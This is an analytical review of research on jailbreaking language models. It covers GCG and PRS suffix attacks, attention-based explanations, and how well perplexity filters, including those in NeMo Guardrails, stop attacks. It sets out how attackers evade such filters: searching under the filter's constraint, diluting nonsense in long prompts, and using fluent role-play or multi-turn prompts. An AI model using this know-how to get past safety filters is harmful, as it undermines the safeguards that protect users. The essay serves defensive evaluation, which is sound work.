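*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) claims that every jailbreak reduces the model's attention to the harmful request. If so, this reduction should appear wherever the attacker puts the tokens. But *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports successful attacks that don't fit this account.

They used GCG to optimise tokens either before or after each of 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. These are the success rates when the tokens stayed where the search had put them:

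| Model (7 billion parameters each) | Before the request | After the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral | 71% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 91% |

With 100 requests, only the differences for Mistral and Qwen are large enough to be meaningful, and they point in opposite directions, so neither position is generally better.

Eddoubi and colleagues then measured attention from the words of the harmful reply to the optimised tokens and to the request. With a suffix, attention to the optimised tokens was higher in the later layers, as earlier studies had found. With a prefix, the request received most of the attention in most layers, even though the attack had succeeded. The prefix received more attention in the earlier layers, but this only narrowed the difference between the prefix and the request, and only in some cases.

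A possible explanation is that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A suffix can't change the states of the request's tokens, so it has to compete with them for attention from later tokens. A prefix comes first and can alter the request's states. The reply could then attend to the request as usual but receive different information from it. The greater attention to the prefix in early layers fits this account, but Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test it. One test would be to copy the request's states from a run without the prefix into a run with it. If the model then refused, the prefix must have acted through the request.

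The two sets of measurements also conflict less than they seem to. Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the information that reaches the template tokens, rather than the words of the reply. A prefix might therefore have high dominance despite its low attention weights. But the prefix results do rule out using attention weights in the later layers as a general test for jailbreaks.

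*SlotGCG* (2026) tested whether the end of a prompt is a good place for an attack. It placed the optimised tokens in each possible position in 50 prompts, ran 100 search steps for each position, and compared the final losses. The end was never the best position, but this is only weak evidence that it is worse than the others. If each prompt had 20 equally good positions, the end would be best in about 2.5 of the 50 prompts on average, and in none of them in about 8% of such experiments. The result does show that the end has no special advantage, so dominance over the template tokens probably isn't the only way to achieve a low loss.

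Refusal directions and successful suffix attacks can both occur in models without attention. Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention to access earlier tokens directly. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found a clear refusal direction in it, and GCG suffixes optimised for each prompt succeeded on 22 of 100 prompts. Strengthening the refusal direction on prompts that a detector flagged as harmful reduced the success rate to 6%. With only 22 successes on one model, it's hard to say whether such models are more or less vulnerable than those with attention.

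### Is rarity the cause?

None of these studies varied only the rarity of a suffix. They compared optimised suffixes with random and natural text, which helps answer only part of the question.

Rarity alone isn't enough to suppress the refusal direction, since the random suffixes that Arditi and colleagues tested left it almost unchanged. The suffixes that Ball and colleagues studied also support this. All came from a search with no fluency constraint, so presumably nearly all were nonsense, but on each model the three most successful reduced the alignment with refusal a great deal, while the three least successful barely reduced it.

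GCG suffixes are both rarer than plain natural text and optimised to produce a harmful answer. Either difference could explain their dominance, so comparing them with natural text doesn't settle whether rarity helps an optimised suffix.

The evidence on sinks gives some reason to doubt that rare tokens are necessary. The usual sinks include punctuation, the start-of-text marker and chat template markers, which are among the most common tokens a model sees. Geiping and colleagues found that pieces of a turn marker recur in successful attacks on Llama 2, possibly because they attract attention. Common tokens in unusual places would still form rare pairs, though, so a bigram filter might catch them.

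An unusual input can also disturb attention without any optimisation. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies prompts that repeat a single word many times. Models asked to continue the repetition often drift into unrelated text, a failure the paper links to attention sinks. Such a prompt looks strange to a person, but its perplexity under a neural language model is probably low, because the next word is easy to predict after a few repetitions. The failure concerns repetition, not refusal, so it shows only that text can interfere with sinks even when its tokens are easy to predict.

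*Attention Is Where You Attack* states that its adversarial tokens can have low perplexity while drawing strong attention from the heads involved in safety. It also reports that the model's safety behavior holds up when these heads are switched off, but not when they are misdirected. If low-perplexity tokens can reliably misdirect them, a perplexity filter wouldn't remove this weakness.

Some evidence suggests that jailbreaks written in unusual text transfer less well between models. Angell and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that jailbreaks in which the model plays a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. They suggest that attacks in natural language use representations that many models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of one model. Optimised suffixes are a different kind of attack from either, but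 if they also depend on such quirks, a fluency constraint could make them less successful on the original model but able to transfer to more models.

Most of the data for a better test already exist. Someone could calculate the bigram perplexity of each of the 40,000 suffixes that Ball and colleagues generated and add it to their regression. If rarer suffixes pushed harder against refusal than others for which the search had reduced the loss by the same amount, rarity would probably have an effect of its own. A second test would measure dominance and suffix push for suffixes optimised under a fluency constraint and compare them with unconstrained suffixes of the same length and success rate. If the two groups matched on both measures, the mechanism wouldn't depend on rare text, and a filter would only make suitable suffixes harder to find.

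## How does a perplexity filter work, and what does it stop?

A perplexity filter checks each input before a chat model answers it. It uses a language model or a table of n-gram counts to compute the perplexity of either the whole input or each short window of it. The filter rejects the input if the perplexity of the whole input, or of any one window, is above a threshold. Whoever runs the filter usually scores a collection of natural text and sets the threshold above most of the scores.

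The filter measures how predictable a text is, which has little to do with what the text means. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities for three similar sentences. "This film is good" scores 137, and "This film is bad" scores 237, although it means the opposite. "This film is goodd" means the same as the first sentence, but the extra letter raises the score to 1,045.

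### What averaging hides

Perplexity is an average, so a few very odd tokens can pass if the tokens around them are ordinary. This is easy to calculate for the bigram filter of Boreiko and colleagues, which uses eight-token windows and a limit of 38,276.

Suppose that a common pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a rare one 1 in 10 million (both invented). With r rare pairs among the seven in a window,

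perplexity = (1,000^(7 − r) × 10,000,000^r)^(1/7)

| Rare pairs in the window | Perplexity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | Passes |
| 1 | about 3,700 | Passes |
| 2 | about 14,000 | Passes |
| 3 | about 52,000 | Fails |
| 7 | 10,000,000 | Fails |

So this window can contain at most two rare pairs, or three if we use the earlier figure of 1 in 100 for a common pair. A misplaced token usually forms a rare pair with each of its neighbours, so two rare pairs often mean one misplaced token.

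Averaging hides nonsense much more when the filter scores the whole input at once. If the last 20 tokens of a 100-token prompt are nonsense, so that 20 of its 99 pairs are rare, its perplexity is about 6,400, although every window inside the nonsense scores 10 million. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same 20 tokens give a perplexity of about 1,200, only slightly more than the 1,000 it would have without them. Ordinary prompts differ from each other by more than that, so no threshold on the whole-text score could reliably separate the 1,000-token prompt with the nonsense from the one without it.

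### Whole prompts and their length

In August 2023, a month after GCG came out, Alon and Kamfonas published one of the first tests of the idea, *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of whole prompts. They ran GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna for 67 harmful requests, which produced about 1,400 prompts with suffixes. For comparison, they collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including conversations with GPT-4, reading-comprehension questions and requests for code.

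Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The exceptions included prompts that still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of 20 exclamation marks, which scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas excluded them because nobody had shown that they break a model. All the other suffix prompts scored above 200.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the suffix prompts. Many of these were very short, so one unexpected word could dominate the average, as in the film example. Suffix prompts are longer because the attacker adds the suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. Such a classifier can treat high perplexity as more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one.

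They compared the methods by F2, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to the share of attacks caught. The best fixed threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2%, and the classifier scored 94.2%. A threshold of 400 scored 83.3%. It must have caught at least as many attacks as the threshold of 1,000, so its lower score came from more false alarms.

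The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test data, and the published scores imply only about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. This is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The ordinary test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, whereas real users would also send kinds of text the classifier had never seen. GCG also produced about 20 suffixes for each request, so unless the researchers kept these together when splitting the data, the training set contained suffixes similar to those in the test set. They also counted every suffix prompt as an attack, whether or not it would have jailbroken a model, so the results show how well the filter recognises GCG's output, not how many successful jailbreaks it prevents.

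### Short windows

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested one filter on the whole prompt and another on windows of 10 tokens, to deal with dilution. (This is not the Jain whose team trained a model on an artificial language.) Both filters used self-perplexity, in which the protected model scores its own input.

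The threshold is the highest perplexity of any prompt in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. For the windowed filter, it is the highest perplexity of any window in the same collection. All these harmful requests therefore pass the filter. The model should refuse a plain harmful request by itself, so the filter only needs to catch the suffix that would stop it from refusing.

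They tested suffixes that GCG had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco, an open chat model of the same size, against five chat models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to Guanaco, 79% to Vicuna and 4% to ChatGLM. For every model, the whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes, and the windowed filter let through almost none.

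The two filters did equally well because AdvBench requests are about a sentence long. A 20-token suffix is a large part of such a prompt, so there is little ordinary text to dilute its perplexity. The windowed filter should do better than the other on longer prompts, such as those that PRS builds from its template.

The threshold was also quite strict for general use. On average, 93.7% of ordinary instructions passed the whole-prompt filter and 91.1% passed the windowed one. The highest value in a small set of similar requests is a poor guide to how much normal traffic varies. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop one ordinary request in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

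If a fixed window is much longer than a nonsense string, the surrounding text dilutes the string, but in a very short window a single unusual word can exceed the threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* avoids choosing a window length by labelling each token as ordinary or adversarial. A token is suspicious if a small language model gives it no higher a probability than it would have if all characters were equally likely. A penalty for changing labels from one token to the next favours continuous runs of suspicious tokens, so one strange name in a normal sentence needn't set off the filter. The labels also show which part of the prompt set it off.

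### Why pairs of tokens work better than longer sequences

Boreiko and colleagues' filter also uses windows, but replaces the neural model with counts of adjacent pairs (bigrams). Longer n-grams did worse because many harmless ones are missing from the counts, and the number missing grows quickly with length.

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs. A corpus of a trillion tokens could contain each pair a thousand times on average, so the absence of a pair of common tokens is evidence that people don't write it. There are about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences, so at least 97% of them are missing from a corpus of that size. The corpus could contain at most one in a thousand trillion of the possible six-token sequences.

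Add-one smoothing makes the problem worse, assuming that the team smoothed longer sequences the same way it smoothed pairs. To score the sixth token of a sequence, the filter divides the count of all six tokens by the count of the first five. If those five never occurred together, both counts are zero, and smoothing gives any sixth token a probability of 1 in 32,000. Pure nonsense then has a perplexity of 32,000, and the perplexity of a natural but original sentence moves towards the same value. With pairs, nonsense made of common tokens can score in the millions.

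Since perplexity depends on the model that computes it, one can't compare the thresholds of the three filters directly:

| Filter | What scores the text | What it scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | GPT-2 | Whole prompt, together with its length | Learned by a classifier (about 1,000 if perplexity is used alone) |
| Jain and colleagues | The protected model | Whole prompt, or windows of 10 tokens | Highest value among plain harmful requests |
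| Boreiko and colleagues | Dolma pair counts | Windows of 8 tokens | 38,276, for a pass rate of 99.9% |

### Attacks that ignore the filter

The pass rate of 99.9% makes the bigram filter much more lenient than the ones that Jain and colleagues tested, yet it stops nearly all unmodified suffix attacks. Boreiko and colleagues ran the attacks in their original form against ten open models, with and without the filter. The average success rate of PRS fell from 89% to zero, and that of GCG from 28% to about 1%. (The paper's table prints the last average as 0.09, but the filtered GCG results for the ten models add up to 0.09, so their average is 0.009.)

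A filter can be this lenient because unmodified suffixes have such high perplexity. The median perplexity for PRS against Llama 2 was over 300 times the threshold, so an operator could raise the threshold a long way and still catch a typical suffix of this kind.

The filter blocks the suffixes before they reach the models, so the models are as vulnerable as before. These results also assume an attacker who doesn't know about the filter or doesn't try to get past it. When the same team restricted its searches to strings that pass the filter, the attacks regained most of their lost success.

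### Attacks in readable text

Perplexity filters do little to stop attacks that are fluent by design. Alon and Kamfonas tested their classifier on 23 jailbreaks written by people for GPT-4, and it caught none of them. The sample is small, and a filter that catches one in ten such prompts would still miss all 23 about 9% of the time. But the reason for the failure is clear, because these prompts had about the same perplexity as regular text.

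Two papers from August 2026 confirm this with much more data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards against an attacker who writes fluent prompts. The attack succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and 72% with a filter that scores text in windows, a difference well within the margin of error. The grading model refused to grade some answers, mostly where the attack had worked, but the rates with and without the filter stay almost identical whether one counts all of those answers as failures or all as successes. A guard model, a second language model trained to recognise harmful content, cut the success rate to 3%. It had 8 billion parameters, so it needed far more compute to run than a table of counts.

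*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of readable attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. The paper calls this a failure of deployment, not design, because the detector's inventors had already said that it doesn't work on prompts written by people. That seems right, but anyone who installs such a filter as their only protection is still exposed to these attacks. Lowering the threshold doesn't help either, because a threshold low enough to stop a jailbreak that is as predictable as an ordinary request will also stop the ordinary request.

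### Google's test on Gemini

Most of these measurements come from small open models. Google DeepMind tried a perplexity filter on its commercial models Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which several newer generations have since replaced. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a different attack from jailbreaking. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user. In the paper's tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise some emails, one of which contains an instruction to send private information to the attacker.

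This setting suits a filter better than ordinary chat does. The system can identify which part of the input came from a stranger, so it can score the email alone, without the user's request and the earlier conversation diluting the result. The researchers set the threshold using harmless emails, which also vary less than the messages people type into a chatbot.

One of their attacks, Beam Search, produces strings that people can't read. The filter caught these fairly well:

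| Target of the attack | Attack emails caught | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68% | 1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with strings developed on Google's open Gemma model | 90% | 0.6% |

Shi and colleagues say Google's filter works extremely well against Beam Search, but it missed a quarter of the attacks on Gemini Flash and almost a third of those developed directly on Gemini Pro. These figures count emails flagged, and some of the missed emails might not have fooled Gemini anyway. The filters that Jain and colleagues tested missed almost nothing. Part of the difference probably comes from the thresholds, since Google's filter flagged at most 1% of harmless text and the filters Jain and colleagues tested flagged 6% to 9%. Beam Search may also produce less extreme strings than GCG.

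The filter did not perform well against Actor Critic, an attack that produces readable text, though the researchers give no figure. They had expected this result, and say that such a filter can work only on attacks that people can't read.

They found that windows of 20 tokens gave the best balance between attacks caught and harmless emails flagged. At that size, the filter caught 81% of attacks and flagged no harmless emails. They report no results for other sizes, so it's hard to tell how much the choice matters. Jain and colleagues had found that 10 tokens worked best on average, but they were testing suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens designed to evade the filter. The best window presumably depends on the length of the nonsense, which a defender doesn't know in advance.

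Shi and colleagues also point out that self-perplexity may require no extra computation. A model already computes next-token probabilities when it reads its input, so a well-designed system can reuse them.

### Perplexity rules in guardrail software

NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library of checks to place around a language model, includes a ready-made perplexity filter. NVIDIA's documentation page for it, *Jailbreak Protection*, describes two rules that use perplexity, both of which calculate it with the large version of GPT-2.

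The first applies to inputs of more than 20 words. It scores the beginning and the end of the input separately and flags the input if either has a perplexity above 1,845.65. Like a window, this keeps a long request from diluting a nonsense suffix. But it might miss nonsense in the middle of a long prompt, and *SlotGCG* showed that attackers don't have to put it at the end.

NVIDIA reports that this rule catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and wrongly flags 0.04% of other prompts. The catch rate is weak evidence about new attacks, because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 prompts. The rule would have caught about 49 of them whatever their perplexities were. The false-alarm rate is more useful, because it shows that a threshold low enough to catch these GCG prompts still lets through nearly all the ordinary prompts in NVIDIA's data. NVIDIA warns that false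 alarms will be more common for code and for languages other than English.

The other rule divides the input's length by its perplexity and flags any result above 89.79. Lower perplexity therefore makes an input more likely to be flagged, the reverse of a normal perplexity filter, even though the same page says that jailbreaks typically have higher perplexity. An input with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 30 scores 100, so the rule flags it. An input with a length of 300 and a perplexity of 3,000 scores 0.1 and passes, although it is much more likely to contain a nonsense suffix. In effect, the rule flags long, fluent prompts, such as the role-play scenarios that people write by hand.

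On NVIDIA's data, the filter caught only 31% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of other prompts. If one input in a hundred were a jailbreak, only about 4% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks. Many harmless prompts are also long and fluent, and NVIDIA found that a substantial number of the harmless prompts it flagged resembled system prompts.

NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Detection Heuristics*, a tutorial for the same library, recommends the two rules as a fast and cheap alternative to having a language model check every input. For inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the rules take 115 to 157 milliseconds on average with a graphics processor, but 2 to 3 seconds without one.

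Small trained classifiers now compete with perplexity filters on speed. Red Hat's *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails* (2026), a guide published in September, uses one with 200 million parameters that takes about 90 milliseconds per prompt on a laptop, though the sample prompts are only a sentence or two long. Of the guide's three sample configurations for the NeMo Guardrails library, two search for suspicious phrases, one uses the classifier, and none includes the library's perplexity rules. NVIDIA also offers a trained detector, which uses embeddings of the prompt instead of its perplexity. NVIDIA's *NemoGuard JailbreakDetect* describes the detector as ready for commercial use.

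The classifier in the Red Hat guide judged 12 of 13 sample prompts correctly, including several readable attacks that a perplexity filter would probably miss. But none of the 13 contained a nonsense suffix, so the guide doesn't show that a classifier can replace a perplexity filter. A single guide also can't show how many companies still use such filters.

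## How much protection remains when attacks must look fluent?

A perplexity filter catches nearly all unmodified GCG and PRS suffixes, but an attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that pass it. Filters are hard to keep secret. NVIDIA publishes the thresholds of its filter, and attackers can learn a lot about a hidden one by watching which inputs it rejects. A filter therefore needs testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

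*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) treats a defence's success rate against any one attack as an upper limit on its strength, because a defence should stop every attack. If a filter stops 100% of ordinary suffixes but 20% of those designed to evade it (invented figures), its strength is at most 20%. Someone may later find a better attack that lowers this limit.

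Image recognition offers a precedent. Jain and colleagues, who tested perplexity filters in 2023, write that researchers had proposed many detectors for manipulated images and that attackers had so far broken them, even without knowing the detector's parameters.

In the adaptive attacks described here, researchers restricted the search to inputs that the filter accepts, steered the search towards such inputs, or altered the finished input so that it would pass.

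### Five attacks on ten models

The broadest test comes from Boreiko and colleagues, who ran five attacks on ten open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, with the same 300 HarmBench requests each time. Besides PRS and GCG, they used three attacks that produce more natural text by design. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request. AutoDAN starts from a written prompt and improves it through many small changes, and BEAST adds one likely token after another. These are the average success rates with the bigram filter that passes 99.9% of natural text:

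| Attack | No filter | Filter, attack unchanged | Filter, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter reduced the number of successful adapted attacks by about 8% for PRS and about 14% for GCG. It appears to solve the problem if you look only at the middle column.

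Adapted PRS also remained far more successful than any of the attacks designed to be fluent. GCG's lead was less consistent, as AutoDAN beat it on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 (50% to 30%) and on Starling, a 7-billion-parameter chat model (64% to 56%). The results for PAIR may also be out of date, because its success depends on the model that rewrites the prompts. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, and a stronger model might write more persuasive prompts.

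AutoDAN aims for readable text, but the filter still blocked about a quarter of its otherwise successful attacks when AutoDAN had not been adapted to evade it. A filter that rejects a prompt if any one window fails the check is more likely to reject long prompts, because they contain more windows. *LatentBreak* (2025) likewise reports that perplexity filters can detect attacks with verbose prompts or long templates, while short prompts with low perplexity get past them.

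The averages combine very different results from individual models. Adapting PRS to the filter lowered its success rate by 19 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 (from 82% to 63%), 15 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 14 on the smallest Llama 3.2. On the other seven models, the drop was 5 points or less. Adapted PRS had its lowest success rate, 45%, on the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, but the filter made little difference there, since PRS reached only 46% without it.

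Newer models were not harder to attack. Adapted PRS succeeded on 63% of requests to the smaller Llama 2, 80% to Llama 3 and 96% to Llama 3.1. The filter uses Llama 2's tokenizer, so it may let through more strings built from another model's tokens. This alone doesn't explain the results, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have tokenizers of the same kind and size, yet the filter lowered PRS's success rate by 15 points on Llama 3 and 1 point on Llama 3.1.

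### What a stricter threshold adds

A filter that passes 99.9% of natural text is very lenient, so an operator could tighten it. Boreiko and colleagues tried this on the smaller Llama 2 with the first 50 HarmBench requests. Under the lenient filter, adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of them. The attack had difficulty exceeding 25% when the threshold was set to pass 95% of natural text.

This is a substantial reduction, but to achieve it the operator must turn away far more ordinary users. The reduction is also only an upper limit on the protection, because the search may have missed suffixes that would work. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that current attacks perform poorly under the tight constraint and leave finding the best possible attack to future work.

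A second experiment casts doubt on whether the 25% would hold in practice. The team took the PRS and GCG attacks developed on Llama 2 at each threshold and tried them on six larger models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and two other open models. They used the best attempt for each of the 50 requests, whether or not it had worked on Llama 2. On most of the larger models, success stayed high at every threshold, even though tightening the filter had made the attacks fail on Llama 2.

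Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the constraint pushes the search towards weaknesses that many models share. A simpler possibility, at least for PRS, is that the readable template around the request accounts for most of the attack's success on the larger models, in which case the threshold for the suffix would matter little. Running the template without a suffix would show which explanation is right. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta had trained extensively for safety, resisted best. Hermes 3, another of the open models, comes from the same base model but had no such training, so the high success rate against it is only weak evidence of the attack's strength.

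These results don't support the team's conclusion that a perplexity filter run by the provider could improve safety significantly with little downside for users. If transferred attacks succeed about equally often at every threshold, a stricter filter gives little extra protection against someone who develops attacks on a small model first.

### Why the 2023 filter seemed to hold

In 2023, Jain and colleagues reached a much more hopeful result. They gave GCG a second goal, low perplexity, alongside the harmful answer, and the search could not achieve both at once. When they weighted low perplexity moderately, the attacks almost always passed the filter that scores the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed the one that scores it in windows. When they weighted it more heavily, the attack became no more effective than a plain harmful request.

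Jain and colleagues' most successful variant jailbroke the models 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% of its strings passed the windowed filter. At most 32% of the strings could therefore have both passed the filter and jailbroken a model. If the two outcomes were independent, only about 17% would have. They concluded that, with the search methods then available, the defence succeeds even against an attacker with full knowledge.

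The whole-prompt filter fell first. Kim and colleagues tested it on a task that needs no judge. They trained three chat models of 7 billion parameters never to write the word "purple", then tried to make them write it. An answer either contains the word or it doesn't, so nobody can blame a failure on a vague definition of harm. These are the shares of test questions on which the model avoided the word, with the perplexity filter in place:

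| Model | Unmodified GCG suffixes | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (trained to follow instructions) | 100% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 2 chat | 100% | 24% |

Almost all the adapted inputs had a lower perplexity than any of the natural questions, so any limit low enough to catch them would also reject every natural question. According to Kim and colleagues, adding prompt length, as Alon and Kamfonas did, would not help. The attack exploited the averaging in a whole-prompt score, a weakness that scoring the prompt in windows is meant to fix. They did not test a windowed filter, so their result is compatible with the one from 2023.

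Boreiko and colleagues then attacked a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity, and PRS succeeded on 62% of 50 requests. They say the low success rates from 2023 created a false sense of security. The increase is real, but both the attack and the filter had changed. PRS is a much stronger attack than GCG on these models, and the newer filter was far more lenient. It flagged only 0.1% of natural text, while the windowed filter from 2023 flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions.

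The 2023 filter may therefore have looked strong partly because its threshold was strict, which would fit the drop to 25% under the strict bigram filter. Nobody seems to have run PRS against a neural filter as strict as the one from 2023, so it is hard to say how much of that early success was due to the filter and how much to a weak attack.

### Is a more expensive attack a safer model?

The bigram filter and the neural filter left the same success rate on Llama 2, but the neural filter made the attack much more expensive. Boreiko and colleagues measured cost in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The last column converts their medians into running time, at an assumed speed of 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is realistic for one data-centre graphics processor:

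| Filter | Success of adapted PRS | Median operations | Time at the assumed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Bigram counts, windows | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Llama 2, windows | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

An attacker therefore needs about four and a half times as much compute to get past the neural filter as to get past the bigram filter. The attacker can use the bigram filter's table of counts to discard bad candidates before running any model, but has to run a model on every candidate to check it against the neural filter.

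The matching success rates are only rough estimates. Each is based on 50 requests and has a margin of error of about 13 points. The team also stopped the search against the neural filter early to save computing time, so a longer search might have succeeded more often. They also report 62% for a neural filter on the whole prompt, but they didn't run a separate search against that filter. They reused the attacks that had beaten the windowed filter, and all of them passed.

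Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation attackers need counts as protection. Jain and colleagues argue that it does, because real attackers have limited budgets and attacks like GCG already take 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. They consider a defence valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if an attacker with unlimited resources could break it. They point to a method by Nie and colleagues (2022) that cleans images before a classifier processes them. Nobody had broken it at the time, although other researchers suspected that this was only because attacking it took too much computation.

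Boreiko and colleagues call the neural filter "security by obscurity" and say it gives a false sense of robustness. The phrase fits badly, because it normally describes a system that relies on attackers not knowing how it works, and here the attacker knows everything and only needs more compute. Their underlying worry is about measurement. If two researchers have the same compute budget, the one testing the filter that takes more compute to run will find fewer jailbreaks and may conclude that the model is safer, even though just as many working suffixes exist.

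This is a good reason for a researcher who compares models to prefer the filter that needs less compute. An operator cares about how much longer an attack takes. Encryption also relies on making attacks slow, but trying every possible modern key would take far longer than the age of the universe. An increase from 6 minutes to 39 would hardly stop someone who wants the answer to one dangerous question. It matters more to someone who needs a new suffix for each of 10,000 requests, since the total rises from about 950 hours of processor time to 6,500.

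The measurements also overstate how much computation a careful attacker would need. They assume that the program processes the whole prompt again for every candidate, although it could store and reuse part of the work. The search also has to run only once if the suffix it finds works on many requests or if someone posts it online. Boreiko and colleagues note that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as needing no computation by their measure, but they consider such lists a minor problem because developers are likely to patch known attacks in newer models.

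Jain and colleagues point out that someone with a model's parameters doesn't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. The attackers who do need one are mostly those who use a closed model through its provider. They can't compute the perplexity that model assigns to a prompt and would have to estimate it with an open model, so a self-perplexity filter might be harder to beat than the tests on Llama 2 suggest. A filter that uses a bigram table built from public text lacks this advantage, because anyone can rebuild the table.

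### Passing the filter without making sense

A suffix can pass a perplexity filter without being readable. The constrained PRS suffixes are jumbles of English words that a person would immediately recognise as nonsense. But as Jain and colleagues observe, people don't normally check the inputs to a language model, so an attacker gains little by fooling them.

Nonsense can pass because the perplexity limits are high. The bigram filter's limit is higher than the perplexity of guessing at random among Llama 2's tokens. Boreiko and colleagues set a much stricter limit of 5,000 for windows scored by Llama 2 itself, but that still lets through a lot of odd text. Natural prompts have an average perplexity of about 60 under the same model, according to Cherepanova and Zou. Short windows vary more than whole prompts, so the limit has to be far above the average to let nearly all natural windows through.

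The two filters also flag different suffixes. PRS suffixes adapted to the bigram filter had a median perplexity of about 56,000 under Llama 2, or 11 times the neural filter's limit. If the team calculated both figures in the same way, most of these suffixes would have failed the neural filter. An operator could therefore run both filters to catch attackers who had prepared for only one. An attacker who knew about both would search for suffixes that pass both, so the success rate of that search would be the right measure of the remaining protection.

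Passing a fluency filter can be even less informative when the score covers a whole prompt. The adapted inputs in the "purple" experiment scored as more natural than real questions but still contained an adversarial suffix, so it's misleading to call them fluent just because their perplexity is low.

### Attacks in ordinary prose

An attacker can also write the whole prompt in normal language, for example as a story or a role-play. The harmful request is then part of the meaning, and a filter has no odd string to find. *Breaking the Assumptions*, the August 2026 audit in which a perplexity detector missed every attack, used prompts of this kind. The researchers took 100 of them from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and academic papers, and tested them on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters.

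The audit's 3,000 records come from scoring 100 prompts for six models at five thresholds. If the score depends only on the prompt, the audit tested only 100 independent cases, and the higher thresholds add no information because the lowest one caught none. A detector that catches 3% of such prompts would still miss all 100 about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out a detector that catches a useful share of these prompts, but not one that catches a few.

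The choice of model mattered far more than the filter did. The 346 successful jailbreaks that passed the detector are also concentrated in a few models, with about 260 of them from IBM's Granite 4.1. With no defence, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite with 56.

Some details are hard to interpret. Gemma 4 complied with none of the prompts without the filter but with 5% in the filtered records. A filter that only blocks inputs can't cause a jailbreak, so the difference presumably comes from the judge or from variation between answers. The audit used a detector based on ratios between tokens, which differs from the filters of Boreiko et al. and Jain et al. It also reports that this ratio rule filtered out 803 records even though the perplexity signal never exceeded a threshold, and it doesn't clearly explain how these two results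 are compatible.

None of this undermines the main finding, because the attacks in the audit were not even adaptive. Their writers posted them publicly without any particular filter in mind.

Attackers can make each message look even more ordinary by spreading a request over several turns. The same audit ran 6,000 four-turn conversations with a different defence, one that monitors the whole conversation, and attacks succeeded in 42% of them. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single prompts, succeeded 76% of the time. The audit did not run a perplexity filter on these conversations, but such a filter would have had little to detect, since each message was polite and harmless when read alone.

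### Nonsense and prose against frontier models

All the adaptive attacks on perplexity filters come from searches on open models released in 2024 or earlier. Boreiko and colleagues also tried theirs on commercial models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, from 2024. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) comes closest to a comparison on current commercial models. Franco attacked three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

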